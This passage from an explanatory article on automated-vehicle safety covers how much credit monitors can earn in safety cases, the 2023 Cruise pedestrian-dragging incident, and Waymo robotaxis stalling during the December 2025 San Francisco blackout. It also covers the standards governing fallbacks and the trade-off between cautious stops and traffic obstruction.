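Manufacturers also have to show that the chosen monitor makes the car safe enough. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work out how much credit a monitor can get in such an argument. Their example is a network that detects stop signs on German roads. It may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. Leaving out a negligible term, their condition is

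f(1 − d) + u(1 − g) ≤ 0.002

Here f is the rate at which the network misses signs under the conditions it was designed for, and d is the share of these misses that a monitor flags. The variable u is the probability that the car is outside those conditions, and g is the share of such cases that another monitor detects. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the network always fails outside those conditions.

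Kläs and colleagues set u at 0.0005, which limits f to 0.0015 if there is no monitor. Engineers can estimate d, the share of misses that a monitor flags, by testing on German stop signs, because they can collect a representative sample of them. If a monitor flags 85 of 200 misses, the observed share is 42.5%, but Kläs and colleagues use 30% to be 99.99% confident that the true share is at least that high. With d at 30%, the limit on f rises to 0.0021.

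Engineers can raise the share g by using GPS to check whether the car has left Germany. If such departures make up half of the cases outside the design conditions, and the check catches 99% of them, g is 0.495 and the limit on f rises to 0.0025. A novelty detector cannot be counted towards g, because engineers have no representative sample of everything unfamiliar on which to measure its detection rate. They can measure its false alarm rate on a representative sample of familiar images and compare detectors on particular datasets, but Kläs and colleagues write that they "will get no absolute numbers" on detection. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence.

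A manufacturer can, however, record hazards it did not foresee after the cars go on sale. If a fleet recorded 30 such hazards and the novelty detector flagged 24, the detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. This evidence is useful, but it applies to future hazards only if they resemble past ones, and the manufacturer will probably have added the past ones to the training data. The distinction between the GPS check and the novelty detector is also less clear than it appears, because the estimate of u already relies on expert opinion.

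The best threshold depends on how much the detection rate rises as more false alarms are allowed, which nobody can calculate for hazards absent from the test data. An engineer can instead decide how many false alarms are tolerable, for example one every ten hours, and use data from ordinary driving to set the threshold. The car then detects whichever unfamiliar hazards score above it.

### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

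On 2 October 2023, another car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over while she was pinned beneath it. Cruise confirmed that the robotaxi dragged her while pulling over. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), and she was severely injured but survived.

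Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the technical findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the car continued instead of making an emergency stop because it failed to detect where the woman was and misidentified both which part of the car had hit her and its own position. The findings concern perception and localisation, and they don't attribute the manoeuvre to a novelty detector.

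Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car at the kerb is less of an obstacle than one in a traffic lane. But the car must detect what is around and underneath it before it moves, and in this case its perception was wrong. K in the fallback rule therefore varies with the situation. A pull-over may be nearly harmless on average but very dangerous just after a perception failure, which is when a monitor is most likely to trigger one. A fallback that needs less perception than normal driving, such as staying in place, avoids this problem but blocks the road.

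Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied how to certify monitors and fallbacks together in complex systems. Testing the monitor alone would not have revealed Cruise's problem, because the car reacted to the collision and its next action caused the harm.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull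 over. The incident is evidence that fallbacks can disrupt traffic, but it is not evidence about novelty scores, because Waymo's account does not mention a novelty detector.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), gives a similar number but as a count of robotaxis, which is probably a mistake because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

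The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, questioned Waymo in January 2026. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The questions reproduced in a later filing by Waymo (2026) include how many stoppages there were and how long they lasted. There were only three obstructions of emergency vehicles, but one lasted 40 minutes.

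Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. To see how this can happen, suppose 1,000 cars share 20 remote operators, who need 30 seconds for each request and can answer 2,400 an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request in two hours of driving, or 500 an hour across the fleet, so hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, each car sends a request after every 12 minutes of driving, which would be 5,000 an hour if all the cars kept moving. The queue grows until only 480 cars are driving, since they send as many requests as the operators can answer. The other 520 stand still, for an average of 13 minutes for each request.

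Each request in this example could be reasonable, but the cars all encounter the same unusual condition at once, so the disruption caused by one fallback depends on how many others are in progress. Tests on one car at a time cannot measure this. The real outage also affected mobile networks, which remote assistance needs, and Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Operators who deal with each car separately may not be able to clear such a jam.

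Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the information helps a car judge whether a dark junction is safe, it improves the signal and allows a better trade-off between stops and risk. But the car may just ask for help less often, which would reduce stops at the expense of more risk. Waymo's account does not distinguish better judgement from fewer requests for help.

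### What standards and rules require

The state a car reaches at the end of a fallback is usually called the minimal risk condition. The 2021 edition of SAE International's standard J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car at automation level 3 may rely on a human to take over, while a car at level 4, such as a robotaxi, must be able to reach the condition by itself. The definition covers stopping in the lane as well as leaving the lane to stop. The Waymo cars at dark junctions and a car parked at the kerb could therefore both meet it, although their effects on other people differ greatly.

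UN Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The system has to detect when it is reaching its limits and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car covers about 167 metres in those ten seconds and another 35 metres braking to a stop at that rate. This is suitable for the end of a motorway or gathering fog, but it would be much too slow for a cone in the car's path, so the regulation has a separate requirement for emergency manoeuvres when a collision is imminent.

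ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that occur without any malfunction, such as when a working perception model misses a pedestrian. It requires manufacturers to search for unknown hazardous scenarios before the car goes on sale and to watch for new ones afterwards. Neither ISO 21448 nor the UN regulation prescribes a novelty detector, so manufacturers can use any form of monitoring they can justify.

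The justification is usually a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe in its specified operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety case must cover the system's whole life, so monitoring must keep checking the assumptions made during design. The plan for each alarm should include an immediate action, an assessment of the consequences and a way to correct the cause. Kläs and colleagues write that older safety standards set numerical targets for whole safety functions, such as collision avoidance, but not for software, which fails the same way every time it gets the same input. They propose deriving the learned component's target from the function's target, as in the stop-sign example.

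Some rules now address obstruction by stopped cars. From July 2026, California's Assembly Bill 1777 allows emergency officials to instruct a robotaxi company to keep its fleet out of an area. To comply, the company needs cars that can still drive away, so a fallback that leaves them immobile in a junction is not enough.

### Caution or obstruction

There is a good case for accepting many stops. A stop usually causes a delay of a few minutes, while a crash can kill, and in an unfamiliar situation nobody has a reliable estimate of p. Hodge and colleagues point out that even a system that performs correctly 99% of the time may be unsafe, because the remaining 1% can contain serious hazards. An operator can also start with a low threshold and raise it as evidence accumulates. Waymo says it took this approach with the confirmation checks it introduced during its early deployment, which it is now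 adapting to a larger fleet. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes the choice as one between being cautious, at the risk of obstructing traffic, and driving through so that other cars can move.

The opposing argument is that stopping in traffic is itself a safety failure. *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* (Mexico Business News) reports that San Francisco's transportation and fire officials had recorded dozens of unexpected stops that impeded traffic before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. An earthquake would be worse than a power cut, because more people would need ambulances while more cars stood still. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) reports that Koopman and the engineering professor Missy Cummings want additional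 permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, under which operators would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures.

Much of the disagreement is about whose costs to include in K. The operator bears the cost of a delayed passenger and a remote assistant's time, but the blocked street delays the patient in the ambulance. If a stop costs the operator 1 and the city 5, the operator should, by its own calculation, stop the car at a crash probability of 1.1%, while the city would prefer a threshold of 5.6%. The operator also has a reason to prefer stops because it is more likely to be blamed for a crash than for contributing to a traffic jam.

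Caution is easiest to justify when a single car can wait at the kerb, and hardest when a fleet stops in the road. A manufacturer that relies on frequent fallbacks should therefore test what happens when hundreds of its cars encounter the same unfamiliar condition within an hour, and when the people meant to help them cannot be reached.
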